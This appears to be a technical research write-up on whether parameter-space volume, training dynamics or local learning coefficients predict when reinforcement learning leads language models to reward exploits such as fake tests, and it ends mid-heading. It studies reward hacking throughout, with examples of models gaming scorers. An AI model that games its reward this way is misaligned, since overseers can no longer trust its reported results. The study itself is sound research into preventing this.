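The individual copies also improved less than they first appeared to. On Countdown, the best weight-perturbed copy gained 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it but 2.4 points on new problems. A score on those 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest of several thousand equally good copies would appear 11 or 12 points better than it was.

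Another measurement explains why the two methods behave so similarly. At $\sigma = 0.001$, a linear approximation of how the weight noise shifts the logits correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's most likely next token, but at $\sigma = 0.006$ it predicted only 25.3%. Small weight perturbations thus act largely by slightly changing the probabilities of tokens that were already plausible.

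Dufour and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola went up to 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues also focused mainly on the gain from RandOpt, which depends on selection and voting as well as density. But the result raises a problem for studies of exploits. If small perturbations mainly shift existing token probabilities, an exploit that the model already samples fairly often will also tend to have a high density, so a correlation between density and reach rate could reflect only exposure.

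### The density of exploits

Solution density adapts easily to exploits. Let $p(\theta)$ be the share of rollouts that contain a rewarded exploit and $g(\theta)$ the share that earn the reward honestly. The two densities to compare are

$$\delta_E(c) = \Pr_\epsilon\left[p(\theta_0+\epsilon) \ge c\right], \qquad \delta_H(c) = \Pr_\epsilon\left[g(\theta_0+\epsilon) \ge g(\theta_0)+c\right].$$

If the exploit is almost absent at the start and each success earns a reward of 1, both conditions describe a gain of about $c$ in average reward. Draws should count only if the total proxy reward also rises by about that much, because a perturbation that adds exploits while ruining an equal amount of honest work gains nothing. Among successful training runs, the hypothesis then predicts an exploiting share of

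$$\frac{\delta_E}{\delta_E+\delta_H}.$$

If none of 5,000 perturbed copies reaches an exploit rate of $c$, the density of exploits is below about $3/5{,}000 = 0.06\%$, with 95% confidence. To predict the share of runs that exploit, we also need the density of honest improvements. If 5% of the copies improve honestly by the same amount, the predicted share is at most $0.06/5.06 \approx 1.2\%$. If none of the copies improves honestly either, the samples don't constrain this share.

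Measurement noise inflates the honest density more than the exploit density. Suppose the original model solves 20% of problems honestly, and the experimenter tests each copy on 200 rollouts. Even if no copy is really better, about 250 of 5,000 copies (5%) will appear to have gained at least 5 points. An exploit that normally appears in 0.09% of rollouts, as in the LeetCode environment, will almost never reach 5% by luck. Without a second test on new problems, the experimenter would overestimate the honest density and therefore predict too small a share of exploits.

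The noise scale $\sigma$ must also be chosen carefully. If it is too small, no copy changes enough to exploit the reward, and if it is too large, every copy stops working. The experimenter can measure how far training moves the weights, divide that distance by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of weights, and include the result among several values of $\sigma$. At that value, a random perturbation moves the weights about as far as training does, but in a random direction.

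Random logit biases are a useful control for random weight perturbations. They could easily make a one-token exploit such as "{" common, but they seem less likely to produce a working fake test, which takes many tokens in the right order. If weight perturbations raise an exploit's rate much more often than logit biases of similar strength do, the exploit's density reflects more than a general shift in token preferences.

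### Checking the prediction with a seed sweep

Suppose an experimenter draws 5,000 perturbed copies, confirms the hits on new problems, and then trains 30 times from the same model until every run reaches the required reward. These are some possible results:

| Confirmed exploiting copies | Confirmed honest copies | Predicted share of exploiting runs | Runs that exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
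| 10 | 40 | 20% | 5 of 30 | Consistent with the hypothesis |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 28 of 30 | Strong evidence against it |
| 0 | 250 | At most about 1.2% | 28 of 30 | Strong evidence against it |
| 0 | 0 | None | Any number | No test |

A single match, as in the first row, would be weak support because many wrong theories would also pass the test. Ten exploiting copies among 50 successful ones give a 95% range of about 10% to 34% for the predicted share, and five exploiting runs out of 30 give a range of about 6% to 35% for the share of training runs that exploit.

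Repeating the comparison across a dozen or more environments or starting models with very different predicted shares would provide better support. The observed shares should rise with the predicted ones even among exploits with similar exposure. Otherwise, exposure alone could explain the pattern.

The results in the second and third rows would count against the hypothesis only if they held at every $\sigma$ at which copies still work. They would then show that reinforcement learning favours exploits beyond their share of the nearby volume, though finding out why would take further experiments.

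None of the studies described here made this comparison for exploits. The studies that perturbed language models measured only task scores, and those that trained language models to exploit a scorer did not estimate volumes.

The LeetCode environment would be a practical place to start, since training there reaches the exploit quickly and the exploit's starting rate is known. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 rollouts each would take a million rollouts, about as many as 20 training runs in that environment, but no gradient updates. Screening the copies first would require far fewer rollouts. Each copy would produce 30 rollouts, and only copies with at least one exploit would go on to the full test. This first stage would take 150,000 rollouts and miss about 4% of the copies that exploit 10% of the time.

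## Why parameter volume can mispredict what reinforcement learning finds

The best evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from supervised learning, where a fixed dataset gives the right answer for every example. The gradient pushes the network towards that answer, however low a probability the network assigns it. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from the outputs it samples.

### Probability times advantage

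A policy with three actions shows the difference. The actions are failing ($F$), honest work ($H$) and an exploit ($E$). Each has one parameter $\theta_i$ and an average reward $r_i$, and the softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_F}+e^{\theta_H}+e^{\theta_E}}, \qquad J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j.$$

Raising $\theta_i$ makes action $i$ more likely and the other two less likely. The derivative of $\pi_j$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ when $j=i$ and $-\pi_i\pi_j$ otherwise. Substituting these into the derivative of $J$ gives

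$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i\sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Each parameter therefore changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage.

In supervised learning with the same softmax, the push on the correct answer's parameter is $1-\pi_i$, which is 0.999 when that answer has a probability of 0.1%. In reinforcement learning, an action with the same probability and a reward of 1 gets an average push of at most 0.001, so its probability rises much more slowly.

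Parameter volume doesn't account for the policy training starts from. If an experimenter draws the three parameters, one per action, independently from the same distribution, each action is the most likely in a third of the draws. When honest work and the exploit both earn enough to count as success and the third action doesn't, the volume hypothesis predicts that half of successful runs exploit, whatever the starting policy.

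### How early luck decides between equal rewards

Geodesic, a research group, used this three-action model in 2026 to study how the starting policy affects training. In one version, two actions earn the same high reward and the third earns less. The two good actions always have the same advantage, so the one with the higher probability gets the larger update. With exact gradients, the logarithm of the ratio between them changes at the rate

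$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_H} = (\pi_E-\pi_H)(r-J),$$

where $r$ is their shared reward. A small head start therefore keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes fails.

Geodesic also simulated training with sampled rollouts, using a method that resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the starting policies gave both good actions the same probability, some runs ended up favouring one action and some the other. The runs differed less when the batches were larger and the learning rate was lower.

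A single update can give the exploit a substantial head start over honest work. Suppose the policy fails 90% of the time and chooses the exploit and honest work 5% of the time each, with a reward of 0 for failure and 1 for either of the others. A group of eight rollouts happens to contain one exploit and seven failures. The exploit's parameter rises by $\eta \times \frac18 \times \frac78 = 0.109\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the failure parameter falls by the same amount, and the honest parameter doesn't change. With $\eta = 5$, the exploit's probability rises to 13.1% and that of honest work to 7.6%, making the exploit 1.7 times as likely as honest work. With $\eta = 1$, the ratio would be only 1.1.

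### A delayed exploit that wins in the end

In Geodesic's second version, honest work earns 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the exploit always works and earns 1. Training with exact gradients leads to the exploit if the two start equally likely, but the policy learns honest work first if the exploit's starting probability is low enough.

For example, take a policy that fails 90% of the time, works honestly 9% of the time and exploits 1% of the time. Its average reward is $0.09\times0.8 + 0.01\times1 = 0.082$. With a learning rate of 1, the first update is:

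| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in parameter | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 90% | 0 | −0.082 | −0.0738 | 88.7% |
| Honest | 9% | 0.8 | 0.718 | +0.0646 | 10.2% |
| Exploit | 1% | 1 | 0.918 | +0.0092 | 1.07% |

The exploit has the largest advantage, but honest work gets a push seven times as large because it is nine times as common. If the policy still failed 90% of the time, the exploit would have to start at least 78% as common as honest work to gain on it at the first step.

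If we continue this calculation with exact gradients, honest work reaches about 91% by step 20. The exploit rises to about 2%, then falls to a minimum of about 0.3% around step 500. By then, failures are so rare that the average reward is almost 0.8, which leaves honest work with almost no advantage, while the exploit still has an advantage of 0.2. The exploit overtakes honest work at about step 1,900, after rising from 5% to 50% in the previous 60 steps. A sweep of 300-step runs would record no onset, and even at step 1,500 the exploit would be below 1%.

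The delay depends mainly on how rare the exploit is once failures have disappeared. With only two actions left and a difference of $g$ between their rewards, the exploit's log-odds $L$ grow at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2g\,\pi_E(1-\pi_E).$$

For $g=0.2$, an exploit that starts at 1% takes about 270 steps to reach half of rollouts, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 2,500. The time is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability, much like the onset times that Lyu and colleagues measured. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar result for GRPO, with a startup time that grows at least in proportion to $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of success.

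Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that delayed takeovers of this kind are inevitable in a simple setting, where the policy is a mixture of fixed component policies and exact gradient training changes only the mixture weights. Components with less than the highest reward eventually disappear, while any initial gap between equally rewarded ones widens. With enough training, the result therefore depends on reward, and the starting policy determines only how long it takes. But real runs have limited budgets, so the starting policy can determine which behaviour an experimenter sees.

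### Does the equation hold for language models?

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The fine-tuned model chose each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, it almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Because the questions differed only in their labels, training had changed which character answered without teaching or removing much ability. But the researchers built this mixture deliberately, and an ordinary pretrained model may not divide so neatly into honest and exploiting policies.

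Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation to the training of a 501-billion-parameter model. Before a run, Reflection AI used a few dozen groups of rollouts to measure how common a behaviour was and how much better it scored than the alternatives. It fitted one learning constant on a single completed run and reused it for the others. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for the reward itself predicted gains that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a common alternative predictor, the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress certain misbehaviours under different reward functions.

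This is good evidence that probability and advantage matter in large training runs, although the misbehaviours Reflection AI names, such as unnecessary formatting, are common and mild. A few dozen groups would rarely include an exploit that appears once in 100,000 rollouts, so the method couldn't predict its growth without another way to estimate its starting rate.

The three-action model gives each action its own parameter, so it also omits an important effect: in a network, an update to one output changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation for language models, in which an output's growth depends on all the sampled outputs, each weighted by how strongly it is linked to that output. An exploit can therefore become more common before the policy ever samples it, if it is closely linked to a sampled output that earns reward.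 In the two-observation policy described earlier, such a link pulled training towards honest work.

### A broad target that is far away

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a model that includes distance, which the three-action model lacks. An agent learns to move to a target in a $D$-dimensional space. The policy chooses an average endpoint $b$ and adds random exploration noise. The reward is high near the target $b^*$ and falls with distance from it, following a bell curve.

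The agent learns about the target only when an attempt lands near it. Let $s$ be the effective width of the target, which combines the width of the rewarded area with the spread of the exploration noise, and let $d$ be the initial distance between $b$ and $b^*$. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, the learning time is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,s^{D+4}}{\eta\,G}\cdot\frac{e^{d^2/2s^2}}{d^2},$$

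where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ sets the total size of the reward. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the squared distance. This has the same cause as the $1/p_0$ delay, since the chance that a random attempt lands near the target is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2s^2}$.

How long training takes to reach an exploit depends mostly on the exploit's distance from the starting policy divided by its width. Suppose an honest region is four widths from the starting policy, and an exploiting region is twice as wide but three times as far away, so it is six of its own widths away. In ten dimensions, the exploiting region has about 1,000 times the volume. But the time to reach a region includes the factor $e^{k^2/2}/k^2$, where $k$ is the distance in widths, and this factor is about 10,000 times as large for $k=6$ as for $k=4$. If both regions give the same reward at their centres,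 the exploit takes even longer than this factor suggests, because a wider region also has a gentler slope. A study that compared only the volumes would predict that training almost always finds the exploit, but training would almost certainly find the honest solution first.

But width still matters at a fixed distance. If a target is six widths away, doubling its width puts it three widths away, and the same factor falls more than 100,000-fold. Volume is therefore a poor predictor when regions lie at very different distances from the starting policy, and a better one when the distances are similar.

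Vastola and Rajan also found ways to avoid the exponential delay. If the agent adjusts its exploration to match its remaining error, learning time grows only with the cube of the distance. Large variation in the situation between episodes can have a similar effect without deliberate adjustment, because the agent's responses to that variation temporarily spread its attempts over a wider area. A varied set of prompts might likewise help a language model find distant exploits, although nobody has tested this.

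The number of actions in an episode made little difference, because the agent first learned to reach the target and then refined its route. So an exploit that takes 20 actions may be no harder to reach than one that takes two, if exploration is equally likely to produce both. That often won't be true for language models, which usually have to get several specific actions right. The theoretical model also uses a simple linear policy with separate parameters for every time step, so its formulas show what is possible but can't predict onset steps for a real network.

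### Sampling outputs or perturbing weights

GRPO explores by sampling different outputs from one set of weights. Evolution strategies (ES) explores by adding noise to the weights themselves. With $N$ noisy copies, the update used by Qiu and colleagues is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$, and $Z_n$ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

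An exploit can be easy to find with GRPO and hard to find with ES, or vice versa. Suppose the policy produces an exploit in one rollout in 1,000. With 256 rollouts per step, GRPO samples it about once every four steps. If ES uses greedy decoding, each perturbed copy of the model always writes its most likely next token, so ES finds the exploit only when the noise makes a copy's greedy output exploit the reward. If that happens in one copy in 1,000, ES with 30 copies finds the exploit about once every 33 iterations. The volume of exploiting weights near the current weights should therefore predict how often ES finds an exploit better than it predicts how often GRPO does.

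The claim that ES hacks rewards less than GRPO is therefore particularly relevant. In their experiment with short answers, Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 1,000 iterations. The GRPO settings differed in their KL-divergence penalty for drifting from the original model, and the ES runs had no penalty.

| Method | Drift penalty | Reward hacking observed | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence |
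|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | Yes | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | No | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | No | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| ES, smaller noise | None | No | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| ES, larger noise | None | No | 0.919 | 0.813 |

The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, so they don't show whether the nonsense answers scored better than honest short ones. If none of the eight ES runs hacked, the true hacking rate could still be as high as 31%, the 95% upper limit. GRPO also stopped hacking with a penalty of only 0.0167, so a small change to the training recipe may have mattered as much as the choice of method.

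The February 2026 revision still says that ES is "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods, and the abstract by Qiu and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 also lists reduced susceptibility among the advantages of ES. "Inherently" goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only one reward function and one model. The revision acknowledges that there is still no direct evidence for its broader explanation, that ES smooths out a jagged reward landscape.

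*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the solutions that evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO reached when training Qwen3-4B on number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. Accuracy was similar, but after the first task ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO. The two updates were nearly at right angles, yet accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two solutions.

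Most of the distance that ES covered seems to have been a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task. If $d$ is now the number of parameters and $T$ the number of iterations, such a walk covers a distance of about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}.$$

With four billion parameters, 100 iterations, 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.00075, this gives 87, almost exactly the measured distance of 87.28. A long move by ES is therefore weak evidence that it has found a different or broader kind of solution. Hoy and colleagues didn't test reward hacking, so the two methods may still differ on tasks where a model could learn either an exploit or an honest solution.

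Their results also complicate the claim that ES changes a model's behaviour less than GRPO does. On the first task, ES had a lower KL divergence than GRPO (0.21 against 0.38). But when they trained the model on one task after another, ES changed its behaviour on other tasks more. For example, training on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

### Why volume could still matter

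Sampled rollouts make training noisy, and the noise might favour broad regions. Random updates can easily move a policy out of a narrow region but rarely out of a broad one, so a long enough run should spend more time in broad regions, even if it reached a narrow one first. Vastola and Rajan cite several studies suggesting that the noise in stochastic gradient descent leads to flatter solutions. The theorem by Elliott and colleagues shows a similar preference in an idealized Bayesian learner.

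However, the noise in GRPO fades as the policy succeeds, because groups with identical rewards produce no update. If 99% of rollouts earn the reward, about 92% of groups of eight will have identical rewards. A policy that exploits almost every time would therefore get few noisy updates that could move it out of its region of parameter space, however narrow that region is. Noise could still matter in large training runs, where other tasks keep changing the weights after the policy has learned to exploit one task consistently.

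Local volume is also linked more directly to learning speed. The length of the gradient of an exploit's log-odds measures how sensitive the log-odds are to small changes in the weights. Doubling this sensitivity doubles the effect of random noise on the log-odds. It also quadruples the speed at which gradient training raises them, because each step moves the weights twice as far and each unit of movement has twice the effect. Exploits that are common among nearby weight settings should therefore tend to spread quickly once the policy samples them.

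But the two effects can differ greatly in size. An exploit with a propensity of 1% needs its log-odds to rise by 4.6 to reach half of rollouts. If weight noise changes the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 0.11% of perturbed copies reach that level. Doubling the sensitivity raises this to 6.3%, almost 60 times as many, while gradient training becomes only four times as fast. Ranking exploits by local volume would then correctly show which one spreads faster but greatly overstate the difference.

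### Varying volume and exposure separately

An experiment could hold exposure fixed and test how much parameter volume helps predict which exploits reinforcement learning finds. Planting exploits through fine-tuning can change both volume and exposure, so it would be better to start from one unchanged model, choose exploits that differ in local volume, and control exposure through the scorer.

Single words in short stories would make this affordable, since a language model already uses thousands of words at many different rates. The scorer would pass the best 10% of stories, as an honest route to reward, and would also have a flaw that passes stories containing one chosen word. The experiment would then go as follows:

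1. Sample 20,000 stories from the starting model, and list the words that appear in about 1.5% of them.
2. Make 5,000 copies of the model with random noise in their weights, and sample 50 stories from each. For every listed word, count the copies that use it in at least 10% of their stories, and test those copies again on new stories.
3. Choose 20 words with a low density and 20 with a density at least ten times as high, keeping the starting rates of the two groups equal.
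4. Train the original model twice for each word with GRPO, using 256 rollouts per step. In one run, the flaw passes every story with the word, and in the other it passes 40% of them. The exposures are then about 3.8 and 1.5 rewarded exploits per step.

| | Exposure 1.5 | Exposure 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | Late onset on either theory | Early onset if exposure decides |
| High density | Early onset if volume decides | Early onset on either theory |

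Twenty runs per cell would be enough to detect a difference between reach rates of 40% and 80%. Changing the acceptance rate also changes the average advantage, which falls from about 3.0 to 1.0 when the scorer passes 10% of other stories. The analysis should therefore use propensity times average advantage as well as exposure.

Step 3 might fail because words with the same starting rate all have similar densities. Local volume would then add little information beyond the starting rate, at least for single words. The experimenter could repeat the test with exploits that need several coordinated steps, whose densities are more likely to differ even when their propensities match.

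Training on the same words with ES would test Qiu and colleagues' explanations for their result. One set of ES runs would use greedy decoding, and another would sample every token, as GRPO does. If ES avoids low-density words in both sets, searching through the weights probably protects against narrow exploits. If it avoids them only with greedy decoding, the protection comes from sampling fewer unusual outputs.

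## Estimating the local learning coefficient of exploiting and honest solutions

Volume estimates depend heavily on a cut-off that the experimenter chooses, as they did for Pythia 31M. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't rely on a single cut-off because it measures how fast the volume shrinks as the cut-off tightens. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, the LLC also determines which policy is favored among those that earn the same reward, so comparing the LLCs of exploiting and honest solutions would be a natural test of the broad hypothesis.

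### How volume shrinks with tolerance

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum $w^*$ of a loss function. They consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby parameters whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small tolerances,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the LLC. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so a solution with a low LLC keeps more of its volume as the tolerance tightens.

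Two loss functions with two parameters each show the difference. The loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is a round bowl, and the parameters within the tolerance form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero everywhere along both axes, which leaves far more room near the minimum. Its area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, these are the shares of parameter space within two tolerances:

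| Loss | LLC | Within 0.0001 | Within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 | 19% | 2% |

If the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions around a minimum, the LLC is $d/2$. Neural networks usually have much lower LLCs, because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect.

The LLC leaves out the constant $c$, which can greatly affect the volume at any real tolerance. Multiplying the first loss by 100 leaves its LLC at 1 but divides the area at every tolerance by 100. With a million parameters, the same change would divide the volume by $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. An exploit and an honest solution with equal LLCs could therefore have very different volumes.

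In reinforcement learning, the regret $G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$ replaces the loss, where $R(w)$ is the average proxy reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest average the network can achieve.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues, adapted to regret, instead draws parameters near the checkpoint $w^*$ with probability proportional to

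$$\exp\left\{-n\beta\,G(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The product $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids regret, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it stays close to the checkpoint. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[G(w)] - G(w^*)\right).$$

We can see why this works by ignoring the pull towards the checkpoint. If the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the amount of parameter space with excess regret close to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Weighting this amount by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$ gives a distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess regret by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

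Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples by taking small training steps and adding noise to each:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{s}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla \hat G(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\right] + \sqrt{s}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $s$ is the step size, $\nabla\hat G$ is the gradient of the regret estimated from a batch of rollouts, and $\xi_t$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The experimenter usually discards the early steps, before the regret has settled. Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps per checkpoint, with 4,800 rollouts per step, $n\beta = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 200$ and a learning rate of one millionth. They looked for three signs of a bad estimate:

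| Warning sign | Problem | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Samples often do better than the checkpoint | The sampler is training the model | Weak pull, high $n\beta$, small steps |
| Samples do about as badly as an arbitrary policy | The sampler has left the solution | Weak pull, low $n\beta$, large steps |
| Samples do almost exactly as well as the checkpoint | Noise swamps the difference | Strong pull, low $n\beta$ |

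If the sampler leaves the neighborhood of the solution, comparisons between exploits and honest solutions could be especially misleading. Regret is bounded above, unlike the usual loss in supervised learning, so once the sampler reaches policies that earn almost nothing, the LLC estimate is roughly $n\beta$ times the checkpoint's reward. An exploit and an honest solution with equal rewards would then appear to have equal LLCs, even if their geometry differs.

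Good evidence suggests that the estimator can work in large supervised networks. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several weight matrices in turn and for which theory gives the correct answer. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. In a small nonlinear network, the estimates also matched those from a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step. But using small batches removes the mathematical guarantee of unbiased sampling, and sampling in the linear networks started at an exact minimum. Reinforcement learning checkpoints generally aren't at an exact minimum, and they have no comparable set of known answers.

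### The trade-off between regret and the LLC

Elliott and colleagues study an idealized learner that starts with a probability distribution over parameters. After $n$ rollouts, it multiplies the probability of each setting $w$ by $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from those rollouts. The *free energy* $F_n(U)$ of a region $U$ is minus the logarithm of the total weight this gives the region. Around a minimum $w_0$,

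$$F_n(U) = n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The learner favours the region with the lower free energy. As $n$ increases, reward comes to matter more than breadth because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$.

Suppose one solution has a lower regret by $\delta G$ and a higher LLC by $\delta\lambda$. It takes over when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

If the LLC gap is 20 and the regret gap is 0.1, the right side is 200 and the switch comes at about 1,460 rollouts. With a regret gap of 0.01, it comes at about 19,800.

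The learner can therefore prefer an exploit with a higher LLC than honest work if the exploit earns more proxy reward. In an environment like the LeetCode one, a fake test works on every problem, but the model can solve only some of them. If the exploit earns 0.7 more reward on average, then after 51,200 rollouts the formula favours it unless its LLC is more than about 3,300 higher. Predicting which solution the learner prefers therefore requires measuring the reward gap as well as the LLCs.

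When the rewards are equal, only the LLC and the smaller terms remain, and the odds in favour of the broader solution grow as $n^{\delta\lambda}$. Ignoring the constants, an LLC gap of 1 would make the odds about 51,200 to 1 by the end of such a run. This prediction is much stronger than the estimator can test, as the variation between seeds in the gridworld will show.

The takeover point also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the regret gap but leaves the LLCs unchanged, which moves the takeover point in the first example from 1,460 rollouts to about 650. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the same doubling would not change its updates. The formula can suggest which way a preference moves during training, but $n$ is not a forecast of the onset step.

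The proof also requires that no rollout can earn more than the best average return from the same starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. A language model writing a single answer has a deterministic environment, because each new state is the old text plus one token, but an agent whose tools return random results may not. At a suboptimal minimum, the formula also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. If an exploit and an honest solution earn different rewards, at least one of them is a suboptimal minimum, so the experimenter would have to check this condition.

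### From simple to complex policies in a gridworld

To test whether ordinary training follows a similar course, Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps taken. In the runs with LLC estimates, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The researchers trained the policy, a network with 15 convolutional layers, using a basic policy-gradient method. There were only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

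Training typically passed through three phases. The LLC estimates come from 25 seeds:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret stayed roughly level within each phase. At each transition it dropped sharply and the LLC estimate jumped, as the theory predicts. The ratio between the two changes differed from one transition to the next ($p \approx 0.0001$), so the LLC was not just a rescaled version of the regret.

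The timing of the transitions also fits the trade-off. With a discount factor closer to 1, wasted steps reduce the return less, which shrinks the regret gap between the first two phases. In a fit to runs with different settings, raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 delayed the second phase by about 1,000 updates. But a smaller gain in reward also weakens the training gradient, so the delay doesn't show that the LLC caused the order of the phases.

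The later estimates aren't close to the small-tolerance limit in the LLC's definition. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$, an LLC of 329 means the sampled networks averaged 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint, in an environment where no episode can earn more than 1. The estimates are more useful for comparing how broad the solutions are at one level of added regret than as exact exponents.

Elliott and colleagues' experiment does not measure the LLC of a reward exploit, because the corner policy is not one. The scorer correctly checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese, and going to the corner earns less reward than going to the cheese. Training favors this simple shortcut for a while, then abandons it. An exploit earns high proxy reward, so longer training may strengthen it instead. Elliott and colleagues' discussion of reward hacking is mostly about the scorer. They argue that a reward model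 trained on human preferences may learn a simple rule, such as preferring longer answers, which the policy then amplifies.

### A fair comparison between exploiting and honest checkpoints

The gridworld results show why the two groups of checkpoints need similar rewards. The LLC rose more than tenfold as the policy improved, so an exploiting model with a proxy reward of 0.95 might well have a higher LLC than an honest model with 0.3 simply because it has a lower regret. A fair comparison could go as follows:

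1. Choose tasks that the model can learn to solve almost perfectly, and a flaw that pays the same reward as honest work. Countdown-Code comes close to this.
2. Train many seeds from the same starting checkpoint. If nearly all of them exploit, train some with the flaw repaired to get honest solutions.
3. Estimate every LLC under the same flawed reward, the same prompts and the same sampler settings. Under the repaired reward, an exploiting checkpoint would earn almost nothing and would not be a minimum.
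4. Compare checkpoints with equal proxy reward. If that isn't possible, estimate the LLC at several reward levels for both groups and compare the curves.
5. Repeat the estimates at several values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, and check whether the same group comes out lower each time.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the estimates vary. With a standard deviation of 85, as in the third phase of the gridworld, detecting an LLC gap of 100 would take about 12 checkpoints of each kind, and detecting a gap of 20 about 285. With the first phase's standard deviation of 5.7, two of each would be enough to detect a gap of 20. Running several chains from one checkpoint reduces the sampling error but can't replace new training runs.

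The experimenter should also record how often the sampled networks exploit. A neighbouring policy that earns the same proxy reward has the same regret, even if it has switched from the exploit to honest work on half the prompts. A low LLC at an exploiting checkpoint is therefore evidence of a broad exploit only if most of the sampled networks still exploit.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a minimum, and a training checkpoint may not be at one. When exploiting begins, the exploit rate is rising fast and the regret is still falling, so the sampler is likely to continue the training instead of exploring the area around a minimum. It would be better to estimate the LLC after the reward levels off. The experimenter can then run the sampler without its noise term to check whether the reward still rises.

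When the exploit earns more reward than honest work, an honest checkpoint that still exploits in 0.1% of its rollouts would gain reward by exploiting slightly more often. It therefore isn't at a minimum, even if its reward has been level for hundreds of steps. During sampling, the high $n\beta$ amplifies the small gradient toward exploiting, and the chain may drift into the exploit. The estimate would then be too low or even negative, and the honest solution would seem broader than it is. This is another reason to use tasks on which honest work earns the full reward.

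### An LLC that drifts while behaviour stays the same

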